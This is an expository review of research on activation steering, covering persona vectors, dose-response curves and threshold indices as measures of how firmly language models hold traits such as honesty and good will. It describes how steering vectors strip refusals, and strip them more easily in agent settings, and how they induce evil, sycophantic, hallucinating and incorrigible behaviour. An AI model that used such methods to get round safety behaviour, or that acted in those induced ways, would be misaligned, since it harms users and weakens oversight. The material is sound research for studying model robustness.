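# Steering Strength as a Measure of How Robust a Language Model's Character Traits Are

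## What activation steering is and why its strength might measure character

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering its internal state while it generates text, without retraining it or rewriting the prompt. A modern language model is a transformer, which breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that much of this research uses, has 28 layers. At each layer the model computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. The layers work on a running sum, called the residual stream. Each layer takes the current vector and adds to it the output of an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and then the output of a small feed-forward network. The model picks its next token from the final sum.

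Since the layers work by addition, a researcher can add something too. Steering replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector, a direction in activation space, and α is the steering coefficient, the number that multiplies it. A positive α pushes toward whatever v stands for and a negative α pushes away from it. The later layers then compute on the altered sum as if the earlier ones had produced it. Practice differs on where in the text to push: Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, add the vector at every token of the response, while *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) adds it at every token position. The idea descends from activation addition and contrastive activation addition, earlier methods that took v from the difference between opposed prompts.

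### Extracting a persona vector

The usual method for making a steering vector for a character trait, called a persona vector, comes from Chen and colleagues, whose work the AI developer Anthropic summarised in *Persona vectors* (2025). The method needs only the trait's name and a plain-language description. Later papers that reuse the method give the details.

A capable language model first turns the trait description into test materials. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists five pairs of opposed system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), forty questions likely to bring the trait out, and a scoring rubric. Half the questions are used for extraction and half for testing. One question for "evil" is about a neighbour's lost wallet containing a lot of cash.

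The model under study then answers each of the twenty extraction questions under all ten prompts, so only the instruction varies between answers to the same question. Izawa and colleagues count 200 responses in total. In an example from *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026), an evil answer to the wallet question is to keep the cash and return the empty wallet.

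A model told to be evil does not always comply, so a second model acts as judge and gives each response a trait expression score from 0 to 100. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) keeps a pair of responses only if the trait-seeking one scores at least 50 and its counterpart scores below 50. *Persona Matters* (2026) also requires a coherence score of at least 50. Without such a filter, the averages would mix the trait with failed attempts at it. Sometimes no pair passes the filter. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) found that gpt-oss-20b refuses to write the trait-showing answers when "evil" appears in its system prompt, which leaves one side of the comparison empty. The standard recipe therefore yields no vector for a model that refuses firmly enough, which is a problem for measuring robustness this way.

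For the responses that remain, the researcher averages the residual-stream activations over the tokens of each response, averages again within each group, and subtracts:

v = (mean activation, trait-showing responses) − (mean activation, other responses)

Features the two groups share, such as their topics and the general features of answering a question, should roughly cancel. The systematic difference between the groups remains, and researchers hope that this difference is the trait.

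The subtraction gives a different vector at every layer, so researchers have to choose one. Chen and colleagues tested every fourth layer to find where steering worked best. Izawa and colleagues report that this was layer 20 for evil and sycophancy and layer 16 for hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B, and layer 16 for all three traits in Llama-3.1-8B. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) steers at each candidate layer and keeps the one with the highest trait score where coherence is at least 50. The choice matters a great deal. When Feng and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B toward carelessness with α = 1, the trait score was 15.6 at layer 15, 84.4 at layer 20 and 17.5 at layer 25. A researcher using only layer 15 would have concluded that the model's carefulness was hard to shift.

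### What steering toward three traits did

Anthropic tested the vectors by adding them to two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The evil vector made the models talk about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made them invent facts. This is evidence that the vectors can cause the traits and don't merely accompany them. Subtracting a vector suppressed its trait but also somewhat reduced the models' general ability.

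In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built mean-difference vectors for three open models, using the prompts of Chen and colleagues. They raised the coefficient step by step and recorded the highest mean trait score each model reached while its mean coherence stayed at 75 or above.

| Trait | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 4.7 | 3.3 | 21.2 |
| Sycophantic | 63.6 | 89.9 | 86.1 |
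| Hallucinating | 57.3 | 98.7 | 97.2 |

In the table, all three models appear to give up their honesty easily and their decency hardly at all, and Llama's honesty appears firmer than Qwen's. Llama's lower scores may be partly due to the choice of layer, because Jin and colleagues steered all three models at layer 20, while the search by Chen and colleagues had put Llama's best layer at 16. These are also small models, as are most of those in this literature, and many of the papers are preprints.

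### The robustness proposal

The proposal treats steering as a dose-response test. An experimenter steers two models toward flattery, gradually increasing the strength. If model A needs stronger steering than model B before it flatters, then A's candour, the opposing trait, is more entrenched. Steering toward malice tests good will in the same way. In each case, the steering vector represents the opposite of the trait being measured.

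Researchers already reason this way. Feng and colleagues found that a vector for self-interest barely changed their model's behavior, and they took this resistance to reflect "the model's alignment constraints". Zeng and colleagues propose using persona vectors to diagnose models instead of controlling them.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison. They used OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public checkpoints from many stages of its training. They extracted vectors before any post-training and added them to successive post-trained versions at a fixed fraction of the typical activation length. Evil and sycophancy became harder to induce at the stage of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Under the proposal, this weaker response to the same vector at the same relative strength would indicate a more entrenched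 character. The preceding stage, supervised fine-tuning, seemed to make evil easier to induce. They attributed this to easier extraction from instruction-tuned models, but that explanation is odd because every vector in this test came from the base model.

One reason to measure steering strength is that a model's own account of its values is poor evidence of them. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares self-descriptions with human ratings. In the nine models it profiles most closely, the two were unrelated or inversely related on every factor except verbosity. All 25 models rejected a deferential description of themselves, so asking them is of little use for finding out which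 ones are sycophantic. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that, even within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement went with less of the matching behaviour for several traits.

Ordinary behaviour is better evidence than steering of what a model usually does, but it does not show how easily that behaviour would change. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) tested corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. The models were highly corrigible without steering, yet steering moved them strongly toward incorrigible answers. Part of this shift reflects their high starting scores, which had little room to move except down.

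Measuring steering strength could inform a dispute about training. Developers might train a model to have good values but also to set them aside on command, so that people can overrule it. Some worry that such a model's values would be shallow and that it would also set them aside for a manipulative user. Others reply that a model can defer to one legitimate source without its values weakening elsewhere. The two sides predict different behavior under pressure, but the model's everyday conduct might look the same either way. A researcher could train only one of two copies of a model to defer, steer both toward malice, and compare how much steering each needs before it acts maliciously.

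### Frequency, sensitivity and survival

Calling a trait "strong" can conflate three quantities. Baseline expression is how much of the trait the model shows with no steering. Sensitivity is how much the trait expression score changes for a given increase in dose. Survival is how much pressure the existing behaviour withstands before it crosses a preset level, and the dose at that crossing is the threshold dose. The scores Feng and colleagues report show how much these quantities can diverge. In the table below, the preset level is a score of 50, and the last column assumes a straight line between the measured points.

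| Trait steered toward | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 1 | Score at α = 2 | Threshold dose (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 | about 0.6 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 | about 1.1 |
| Solitary | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 | about 1.2 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 | above 2 |

Without steering, carelessness and self-interest are both rare, and carelessness is the rarer. At α = 1, carelessness has risen by 81 points and self-interest by about 5, a difference no one could have predicted from the first column. The two middle rows show how sensitivity (how much a score rises) differs from survival (how much steering it takes for the score to cross 50). Nervousness gains about 84 points over the whole range and solitariness only 32, yet they cross 50 at nearly the same dose because solitariness starts much closer to 50. The robustness proposal concerns survival. Papers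 on steering more often report something like sensitivity, such as the gain in score at one fixed coefficient, and a reader who confuses the two may rank two traits in the wrong order.

### What the inference assumes

Concluding that a model has a firmer character because it took a larger dose of steering requires four premises, each of which can fail while the others hold.

The vector has to capture the trait. If v points only partly in the right direction, the model will need a large push whatever its character, because most of the push goes in other directions. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which linear directions for the Big Five personality traits detected a trait well but steered it less well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) counts the inputs on which a vector moves the model the wrong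 way, which an average score hides. The strongest evidence comes from Jin and colleagues, who trained a controller as well as additive vectors. The controller is a small network that computes the push from the current activation and a description of the trait. At the same layer and under the same coherence requirement, it raised the best evil score from 4.7 to 43.0 in Llama, from 3.3 to 71.5 in Qwen and from 21.2 to 68.9 in Gemma. The controller had the advantage of learning from examples of evil responses, but much of what looked like resistance to evil was still a weakness of the additive vector.

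The behaviour also has to change because the trait changed. A large enough push in almost any direction disrupts a model, and a disrupted model may agree with a false premise because it no longer processes the question properly. Hallucination is the hardest case, since damage and the trait both produce false statements. Izawa and colleagues describe their coherence score as covering clarity, lack of confusion and the absence of hallucinations, so by that definition a successful push toward hallucination should lower coherence. One check is a norm-matched random control, which adds a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. If the random vector shifts the trait score about as much, the result is not evidence about the trait.

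The doses also need a common unit. Jin and colleagues write that the coefficient has "no intrinsic behavioral meaning". The size of the push is α times the length of v, and both that length and the typical length of the residual stream vary between models. Comparing raw coefficients could therefore rank two models by the scale of their activations. Moskvoretskii and colleagues partly solve this by scaling the vector to unit length and stating the dose as a fraction of the typical activation length. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also states its doses in units of typical activation size. Even with these units, a push of 20 per cent may not mean the same thing in two different models.

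Finally, resistance to steering has to predict resistance to other pressures. Outside the laboratory, the ones that matter are hostile prompts, long manipulative conversations and further training. There is some reason to expect a connection. Anthropic found that system prompts that encourage a trait activate its persona vector before the response begins, and that activity along these vectors helps predict the effect of training data. Prompts and steering may therefore act partly through the same direction. But *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) tests depth of character with adversarial prompts meant to break superficial role-play, and a ranking by prompts need not agree with a ranking by steering dose.

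Feng and colleagues report conflicting results for self-interest, their label for the low end of agreeableness. It hardly changed in the test tabulated above. But on a separate benchmark with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, simply instructing the model to take on the low-agreeableness personality scored 4.75 out of 5, and so did steering. The two tests used different judges, questions and scales, so it is hard to say which result better describes the trait. It would be rash to conclude from the first that a model will stay unselfish when a user asks it to be selfish.

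## From a response curve to a robustness score

To measure a threshold dose, the experimenter runs a sweep, generating answers at several doses while keeping the model, vector, layer and questions fixed, and plots the average trait expression score against the dose. To compare two traits or models, the experimenter then has to reduce each dose-response curve to a single number. There are several ways to do this, and they can rank the same two traits in opposite orders.

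Choosing doses is hard because behaviour often changes over a narrow range. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) gives an example from earlier data, in which a vector pushed Llama-3.1-8B away from refusing requests. The model refused 72 per cent of the time at dose 4 and never at doses 8, 12, 16 and 32. The rest of the drop happened between 4 and 8, where nobody had tested a dose, so the measurements at the three highest doses don't help locate it. Pinto's minimum standard for a sweep is five doses that cover at least a fourfold range and lie on both sides of the midpoint. Only one of the 25 earlier pairs of sweeps that Pinto checked met this standard.

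### Why the curve should be S-shaped

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) used a much simpler model than a transformer to derive the expected shape of the response curve. The model's vocabulary is divided into non-overlapping concepts, so "evil" is just a set of words. Each context contains words from only one concept, and a word is more likely after a context of its own concept than after any other. The model stores one vector per context and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for every possible next word. They assume the model is perfectly trained, meaning its probabilities exactly match the frequencies in its training data. The steering vector is the usual difference of means.

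In this model, steering reweights the vocabulary. For each word z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after contexts that show the target concept, minus its average log-probability after the contrasting ones. Steering at strength α then changes the word's probability from p(z) to

p_α(z) = p(z)·exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·exp(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding up p_α(z) over the words in the target concept gives F(α), the probability that the next word expresses the concept. Its rate of change is

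dF/dα = F(1 − F)·g(α)

where g(α) is the average of M among the concept's words minus its average among all other words, both weighted by the current probabilities. The product F(1 − F) is tiny when F is near 0 or 1 and largest when F is one half. The curve therefore tends to start flat, steepen in the middle and flatten again near the top. Dividing by F(1 − F) and integrating gives

log[F / (1 − F)] = r + ν(α)

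The left side is the log-odds of the concept, which is zero when the concept is as likely as not and negative when it is less likely than that. On the right, r is the log-odds before any steering and ν(α) is the accumulated effect of the push, the integral of g from 0 to α. Solving for F gives a curve in the shape of the hyperbolic tangent:

F = ½[1 + tanh((r + ν(α))/2)]

For the target concept g is always positive, so the curve never turns down. (Curves from real models sometimes do at high doses.)

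The starting point and the response to steering are separate terms, which is useful for measuring character. The result concerns single words, whereas a judge scores a trait over a whole response. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) treats complete answers similarly, describing steering as a change in the log-odds between two answers.

A researcher who sees no change at low steering strengths also can't conclude that steering is having no effect. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that a concept's probability can rise a great deal while its words are still too rare to appear in sampled text.

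They also derived the cost to the model's general ability, which they measured by cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. For small α, cross-entropy rises by about

½α² Σ_j π_j Var_j(M)

where π_j is how often context j occurs and Var_j(M) is the variance of M over the next words in that context. There is no term in α alone, because a perfectly trained model already sits at the minimum and a small step in either direction costs little. This is good news for measuring traits that give way early. It is bad news for entrenched ones. If one trait has twice the margin of another and equal sensitivity, it needs twice the dose and does roughly four times the damage, for as long as the quadratic rule holds. The firmest traits are therefore the ones that researchers measure in the most damaged models.

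Real transformers behave differently from the simple model at large doses because they use layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each attention or feed-forward step and again before the output. Since every later layer works on rescaled input, the amount it can add is bounded, while αv grows without limit. Eventually αv is so much larger than everything else in the stream that the output depends only on the direction of v and the final output matrix, and no longer on the prompt. Cross-entropy then levels off, and the trait score may too, but the level it reaches is a property of the vector and has little to do with the model's character.

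Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on twelve concepts and eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B. To estimate how often a concept appeared, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and had a judge model label each one. Cross-entropy had the predicted U-shape around zero strength in every model. They describe the prediction of an S-shaped concept curve as "more often true than false". Curves for joy were cleaner than curves for lying, and steering at early layers gave messier results. In some runs, the most likely next token became a punctuation mark. An S-shape is a reasonable default to fit, but the fit needs to be checked each time.

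### Four indices and what each one misses

If ν(α) grows linearly with α, the log-odds of the trait are b + kα, where b is the starting log-odds and k, the trait's sensitivity, is the amount each unit of dose adds. The trait's margin is the distance from b up to zero. For example, an invented trait A could have b = −4 and k = 2, and an invented trait B could have b = −2 and k = 0.5.

| Dose (α) | Rate of trait A | Rate of trait B |
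|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 88.1% | 37.8% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 50.0% |

Without steering, B is more than six times as common as A, but A reaches 50 per cent at a dose of 2 and B only at a dose of 4.

The threshold dose for a preset level τ is

α_τ = the smallest α at which y(α) ≥ τ

where y(α) is the trait score at dose α. At a level of 50 per cent the log-odds are zero, so the threshold is −b/k, the margin divided by the sensitivity. A single quotient can't show which of the two produced it. A third trait with b = −2 and k = 1 would also cross at a dose of 2, though it starts where B starts and is half as sensitive as A. If training raised a threshold from 2 to 4, the model might have moved further from the behaviour or it might have become less responsive to this particular vector. The first would be a change in how the model is disposed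 to behave. The second might mean only that the vector no longer fits.

The ranking also depends on the level chosen. The two curves cross at a dose of about 1.3, where both traits appear 21 per cent of the time. B reaches any level between its starting rate and 21 per cent at a lower dose than A, and so ranks as less robust there. For a trait like malice, a low level is arguably right, since a model that is malicious in 15 per cent of its answers is unusable. Some traits, like self-interest in the sweep by Feng and colleagues, do not reach the level at any dose tested.

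Despite these faults, the threshold has one advantage over sampling ordinary behaviour, because steering can reveal a difference in margin that would take many thousands of sampled answers to find. For example, traits with starting log-odds of −8 and −10 would most likely both appear zero times in a hundred unsteered answers, but if both have k = 2, they cross 50 per cent at doses of 4 and 5.

The second index is the slope of a least-squares line through the scores y_i at doses α_i in a fixed range, with ᾱ and ȳ the averages:

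slope = Σ(α_i − ᾱ)(y_i − ȳ) / Σ(α_i − ᾱ)²

According to Pinto, Tan and colleagues (2024) fitted such a line over seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, with y as the difference in score between two multiple-choice answers. On a log-odds scale, the slope gives k and doesn't depend on b, but on a percentage scale it depends on which doses the line covers. For example, from dose 0 to 1, A gains 10 percentage points and B gains 6, while from dose 1 to 3, A gains 76 and B gains 20.

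Some papers use only two doses. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on synthetic training data, reports the accuracy at a multiplier of +1 minus the accuracy at −1. This difference combines movement toward the behaviour with movement away from it, and two points can't show whether the response curve bends. Some of the reported spreads are also very wide. On one steering task, the baseline scored 16.7 with a spread of 38.4, although the paper's own method scored 40.7 with a spread of 4.2.

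The half-maximal dose comes from fitting a four-parameter logistic curve:

y(α) = L + (U − L) / (1 + exp(−s(α − m)))

L and U are the lower and upper limits, s is the steepness and m is the half-maximal dose, or EC50. (Some versions use the logarithm of the dose.) When L is 0 and U is 1, m equals −b/k and the half-maximal dose is the same as the 50 per cent threshold. Otherwise they can differ greatly. A trait that rises from 5 to 15 per cent can have the same EC50 as one that rises from 5 to 95 per cent, even though steering barely changes the first. An EC50 therefore means little without the fitted limits. The fit also needs doses on both flat parts of the curve. U is a guess if the sweep stops too early, and it may be estimated from incoherent output if the sweep runs too far.

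The last index is the area under the curve, here divided by the range so that it becomes an average score:

area = (1/α_max) ∫ y(α) dα, from 0 to α_max

It uses every measurement and assumes no particular shape. But it depends on where the experimenter stops, as the invented traits show.

| Index | Trait A | Trait B | Looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold dose at 50% | 2.0 | 4.0 | B |
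| Threshold dose at 15% | 1.1 | 0.5 | A |
| Gain from dose 0 to 1 | 10 points | 6 points | B |
| Average score, doses 0 to 2 | 16.9% | 18.6% | A |
| Average score, doses 0 to 4 | 50.0% | 28.3% | B |

Researchers sometimes subtract the unsteered score before taking the area. Over doses 0 to 2, this leaves 15.1 points for A and 6.7 for B, which reverses the ranking in the table. The subtraction removes the effect of B's higher unsteered score, so the index then mostly measures sensitivity. It seems better to report b and k, or the unsteered rate with a threshold and a slope, than to call any single index robustness.

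### The same vector in chat and in an agent

Pinto shows how these choices affect real measurements. The study tests whether a dose calibrated in ordinary chat has the same effect on refusal when the model works as an agent, in a loop where it reasons, calls tools and reads the results. It covers six open models in eight "cells", each a model steered either toward refusing or toward complying. Each cell uses the same vector, layer and 200 test requests in both settings. Pinto dropped incoherent answers and fitted a four-parameter logistic curve to the rest.

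An earlier paper by Pinto had compared the two settings by a gain:

T = (change in behaviour as an agent) / (change in behaviour in chat)

The paper calculated each T from a single dose and called models with T above 1 amplifiers and those with T below 1 attenuators. But a single dose can't distinguish a curve that has shifted left from one that has grown taller. Pharmacologists call the first a change in potency, which is how small a dose is enough, and the second a change in efficacy, which is how large the effect can become. If the agent's curve is only further to the left, T is well above 1 at low doses, where the agent has begun to respond and the chat model hasn't, and close to 1 at high doses, where both responses have levelled off. A taller curve could produce the same T at any one of those doses.

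With full sweeps, Pinto could score the gain, T, in five cells, and in all five it was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. T fell from 10.05 to 0.84 for Qwen2.5-7B steered toward refusing, and rose from 0.07 to 1.11 for Llama-3.1-8B. At one dose each, the two models had almost the same gain, 1.00 for Llama and 1.04 for Qwen, although Llama needs a larger dose as an agent than in chat and Qwen a much smaller one. Llama was an attenuator by area under the curve (0.97) but an amplifier at its top dose (1.11), and both confidence intervals excluded 1.

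The same objection applies to any comparison of trait scores at a single coefficient, including comparisons between two models. A difference in score at α = 1 doesn't show whether one model needs a larger coefficient to shift by the same amount or can't be shifted as far at any coefficient.

Pinto proposes comparing half-maximal doses instead. Each model has its own unit of dose, so only the ratio in the last column can be compared across rows.

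| Model | Steered toward | EC50 in chat | EC50 as agent | Agent ÷ chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusing | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusing | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Refusing | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Refusing | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Complying | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Complying | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 |
| Starling-7B (excluded) | Complying | 7.3 | 6.9 | 0.95 |
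| OLMo-2-7B (excluded) | Refusing | 16.7 | 37.1 | 2.22 |

The confidence interval for the shift excludes zero in five of the six accepted cells, all but Qwen2.5-3B. The sixth row is worrying because Qwen2.5-7B lost its refusals as an agent at about a third of the dose needed in chat. A developer who tested its refusals in chat would therefore have overestimated how firm they were in the agent setting. A robustness score applies to a model in a particular setting, and it also varies between prompts within that setting.

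Besides the tools, the two settings differed in their prompts. The chat prompt included an instruction encouraging compliance that the agent prompt lacked. The missing instruction could make refusal easier to induce in agents, which would explain part of the shifts in the "refusing" rows. But it should also make refusal harder to remove, so it is unlikely to explain the Qwen result.

Pinto tested other explanations. The residual stream was 9 to 14 per cent smaller in the agent setting in all five cells checked, but that would shift every model in the same direction, and Llama shifted in the opposite direction from the rest. Pinto also found that the unsteered activation already points partly along the steering vector, by an amount that differs between settings, but the correction this implies had the wrong sign for Llama.

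The direction of each accepted shift was robust to the choice of response level, fitting window and curve formula, but its size varied by up to a factor of three depending on the formula. The four-parameter logistic fit best in only one of five cells. In three of the five, the shift near the bottom of the curve differed from the shift near the top, so the curves did not simply move sideways. The fitted upper limits agreed closely between chat and agent, but Pinto declines to infer equal efficacy from this, because when steering removes refusals, the limit is just a refusal rate of zero, however many refusals there were to remove. The claim that shifts go in both directions depends on Llama alone, whose interval includes zero under a stricter rule for selecting doses.

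### A fit that passed through a breakdown

OLMo-2-7B steered toward refusing had the largest rightward shift relative to its chat dose, and Pinto excluded it. When the model acted as an agent, its refusal score rose to nearly 1 at dose 30 and fell to about zero at dose 43. The fall did not mean that the model was willing to help again, because only 2 of its 200 answers were coherent at dose 43, down from 23 per cent at dose 30. In chat, none of its answers were coherent at dose 43, so that dose was left out of the chat fit but included in the agent fit.

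The fitting program made this worse because it could not compute an error estimate for a point based on two answers. It substituted the smallest error it allowed, which gave the least reliable point the greatest weight. As a result, the fitted curve sloped downward, and its midpoint was 37.1, a dose nobody had tested. According to the fit, the agent needed 20.4 more units than the chat model, but it needed 3.6 fewer according to the simpler method of finding where the measured scores crossed one half.

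Anyone relying on the fitted number would have concluded that OLMo resists this push far better as an agent than in chat. Pinto caught the error with a screen fixed in advance. It rejects a cell if a fitted midpoint lies above the dose at which the real vector stops separating the two settings better than norm-matched random controls do. The screen also rejected Starling-7B. The fitted shift and the directly observed shift have opposite signs in both rejected cells and the same sign in all six accepted cells. Eight cells are few, but computing the threshold directly from the measured points as well as from the fit requires no new measurements, and a disagreement between the two is a reason to distrust the fit.

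Several of Pinto's predictions failed. One came from a method for forecasting the shift from measurements taken before the model generates any text. The method had ranked the shifts perfectly in the first four model families and again with five. Before running Gemma-3-12B, Pinto registered the prediction that its shift would be positive and, after scaling, the largest of all, but it was clearly negative. Pinto had also hoped that half-maximal doses would be available for models where the gain could not be calculated. With well-spaced doses, the gain could be calculated in every cell, so the earlier failures came from the choice of doses. The prediction that a single gain would be compatible with no shift in potency held in only two of the three cells where Pinto could check it.

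The study is a single-author preprint, and an automated research system designed and ran most of the experiments under Pinto's direction. The exact shifts it reports need replication. The argument against reading a gain at one dose follows from the shape of the curves, so it depends much less on the exact shifts.

### Problems with the score itself

A well-fitted curve can still mislead if the scores it is fitted to are wrong. In some of the sweeps by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the concept curve rose early, dipped and rose again. They traced one such case, Gemma-3-1B steered toward evil, to the judge. At low steering strengths the model produced words like "cold" and "sad", and the judge counted them as evil because its instructions were to accept any word linked to the concept, even in text that made no sense. A stricter prompt, with examples of gloomy but harmless text, removed most of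 the early rise. With the first prompt, a researcher using a low threshold would have greatly underestimated the robustness of Gemma's good will. Three instruction-tuned judges produced similar curves in a separate comparison, but such agreement doesn't rule out this kind of error if all the judges follow the same loose instruction.

The permissive prompt also affects the top of the curve. At very high strength, the most likely next tokens under the evil vector included "murderous" and "deadly". The judge would count a model that repeats such words as showing the trait, even though the model would not have any character.

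Even when the text is coherent, a judge's ratings may reflect changes in how the model talks while its decisions stay much the same. *Persona Vectors in Games* measures the two separately by having Qwen2.5-7B, the only model in the study, choose an amount of money and explain its choice. In the Dictator Game, where one player decides how to divide $100, steering toward altruism at a coefficient of 3 raised the average gift from $15 to $55, and the model's wording changed along with its choices. In the Apology Game, where the model decides how much to pay a player it has harmed, altruism ratings tripled between coefficients of 0 and 5, but the payment rose by only 50%.

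The results were worse for forgiveness. Steering toward it raised the judge's ratings in every game, but the model's choices became less forgiving in the trust, punishment and partner-choice games. In the Trust Game, the strongly steered model talked at length about rebuilding confidence and then sent a cautious sum of around $30. Without steering, it had been more inclined to sympathise with the other player and take the risk. The ratings therefore give a threshold dose for the model's tendency to hold a grudge, but measured by its choices, the same steering moved the model away from the threshold.

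The measurement is also partly circular. The model that rated the steered answers had also selected the answers from which the researchers computed the vector, so the vector may partly represent whatever that model rates as altruism or forgiveness. When a trait has countable consequences, such as money sent or false claims endorsed, counting them is the better measure.

Multiple-choice questions need no judge, since the researcher only records which option the model picks. But an option's position affects how often models pick it. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) cites earlier work that found performance gaps of roughly 13 to 85 per cent from reordering the options. Its own test used a social-bias benchmark in which the model could abstain by choosing "unknown", and it presented every question with the options in three rotated orders.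 The overall rate of abstaining hardly changed, from 92.6 per cent with "unknown" in first place to about 95 per cent in the other positions, but 7.8 per cent of the questions flipped between abstaining and answering because of position alone.

Steering makes position a bigger problem because a vector can also shift which answer position the model favours. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) describes a mean-difference vector computed from cases where a model favours one answer slot and cases where it favours another. Adding the vector shifts the model from the first slot toward the second. Persona vectors are computed the same way, so if the trait-showing answer is usually option A in the extraction data, the "trait" vector will probably also push the model toward A. If that answer is usually option A in the test as well, the score will rise with dose even if the trait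 does not.

The standard remedy is to present every question with its answers in several orders, balanced so that each answer appears in each position equally often. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* includes a proof that this preserves the true ranking of the answers if position affects every answer equally. Some bias can remain if the effect of position depends on an answer's content. Li and colleagues use a scoring method called Robust Accuracy for the same purpose.

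Balancing the order of the answers does not fully solve the problem for a threshold dose. Suppose a test has two options per question and steering damages the model until it always picks the first. If the trait-showing answer is always first, the trait score goes to 100 per cent. In a balanced test it goes to 50 per cent, which is where many researchers would put the threshold. Steering would then appear to have changed a trait that started at 10 per cent, even though the model was picking the first option regardless of its content.

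*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) separates questions on which the model picks the same content in every rotation of the answer options from questions on which its choice changes. Accuracy under any two rotations can't differ by more than the share of questions on which the choice changes. In a steering sweep, a researcher could report that share at every steering strength and count a question toward the trait only if the model picks the trait-showing answer in every rotation. A model that always picks the first option would then score zero.

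## How the choice of direction changes the dose

A threshold dose depends on the steering vector as well as the model, so a vector with a poorly chosen direction can make a trait look more robust than it is.

### What a misaligned vector costs

Suppose that the log-odds of a trait change in proportion to the push. Let g be their gradient, the list of their rates of change along each coordinate of the activation. Adding αv then changes the log-odds by

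α g·v = α|v||g|c

where |v| and |g| are lengths and c is the cosine of the angle between v and g. The direction of g is the effective direction, along which a push of a given length does the most. A vector at cosine c to it needs a push 1/c times as long for the same change, so the dose doubles at cosine 0.5 and quadruples at cosine 0.25. Two models with identical characters would differ fourfold in apparent robustness if a researcher happened to have the ideal vector for one and a vector at cosine 0.25 for the other.

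The 1/c rule holds only when the effect is linear. In a transformer, the part of the push that doesn't lie along the effective direction also matters, because it lengthens the residual stream, and layer normalisation then scales down the useful part along with everything else. The table gives doses for a simple case in which the unsteered activation is at right angles to both v and the effective direction, and the behaviour changes once the component along the effective direction reaches 20 per cent of the activation's length. Doses are given as multiples of the unsteered activation's length.

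| Cosine to the effective direction | Dose needed if the effect is linear | Dose needed with rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | no dose is enough |

With rescaling, the useful share cannot exceed c at any steering strength. The vector at cosine 0.1 therefore gives a flat dose-response curve, which a researcher could easily mistake for evidence that nothing can shift the trait.

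One experiment in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* tilted steering vectors away from their original direction by planting outliers among the training activations. Steering weakened as the angle grew, though results varied widely over three trials. This weakening suggested that steering works "within a cone of steering directions".

Mislabelled data can also shorten a vector without changing its direction. If a fraction p of the contrasting pairs have their labels swapped, they cancel some of the correctly labelled pairs and leave, on average, 1 − 2p of the original vector. With 30 per cent swapped, the vector keeps its direction but only 40 per cent of its length, so the raw coefficient has to be 2.5 times as large to give the same dose. In the experiments with mislabelled data, vectors lost much of their length but changed little in angle. Stating the dose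 as a relative strength corrects for the lost length, but not for an error in the angle.

A researcher can partly check a steering vector's direction before using it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that when the activation differences from individual training pairs point in a similar direction to their average, steering has larger effects and fewer inputs move the wrong way. The unreliability came mostly from inconsistent direction, with little from inconsistent length. But agreement shows only that the pairs have something in common, which might be a tone of voice that goes with the trait rather than the trait itself.

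### A trait that seemed immovable

The evil scores that Jin and colleagues obtained with and without a learned controller are the clearest case of a weak vector passing for a robust trait. Their aim was practical. They wanted a researcher to be able to request a trait at a given score, such as sycophancy at 60, and get it. Their controller moves the activation along a path,

dh/dt = f(h, t, description)

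where f is a small trained network and the path runs from time 0 to a chosen flow time T, which replaces α as the measure of strength. A program follows the path in three steps. The push can therefore change direction on the way, while a mean-difference vector adds the same thing every time.

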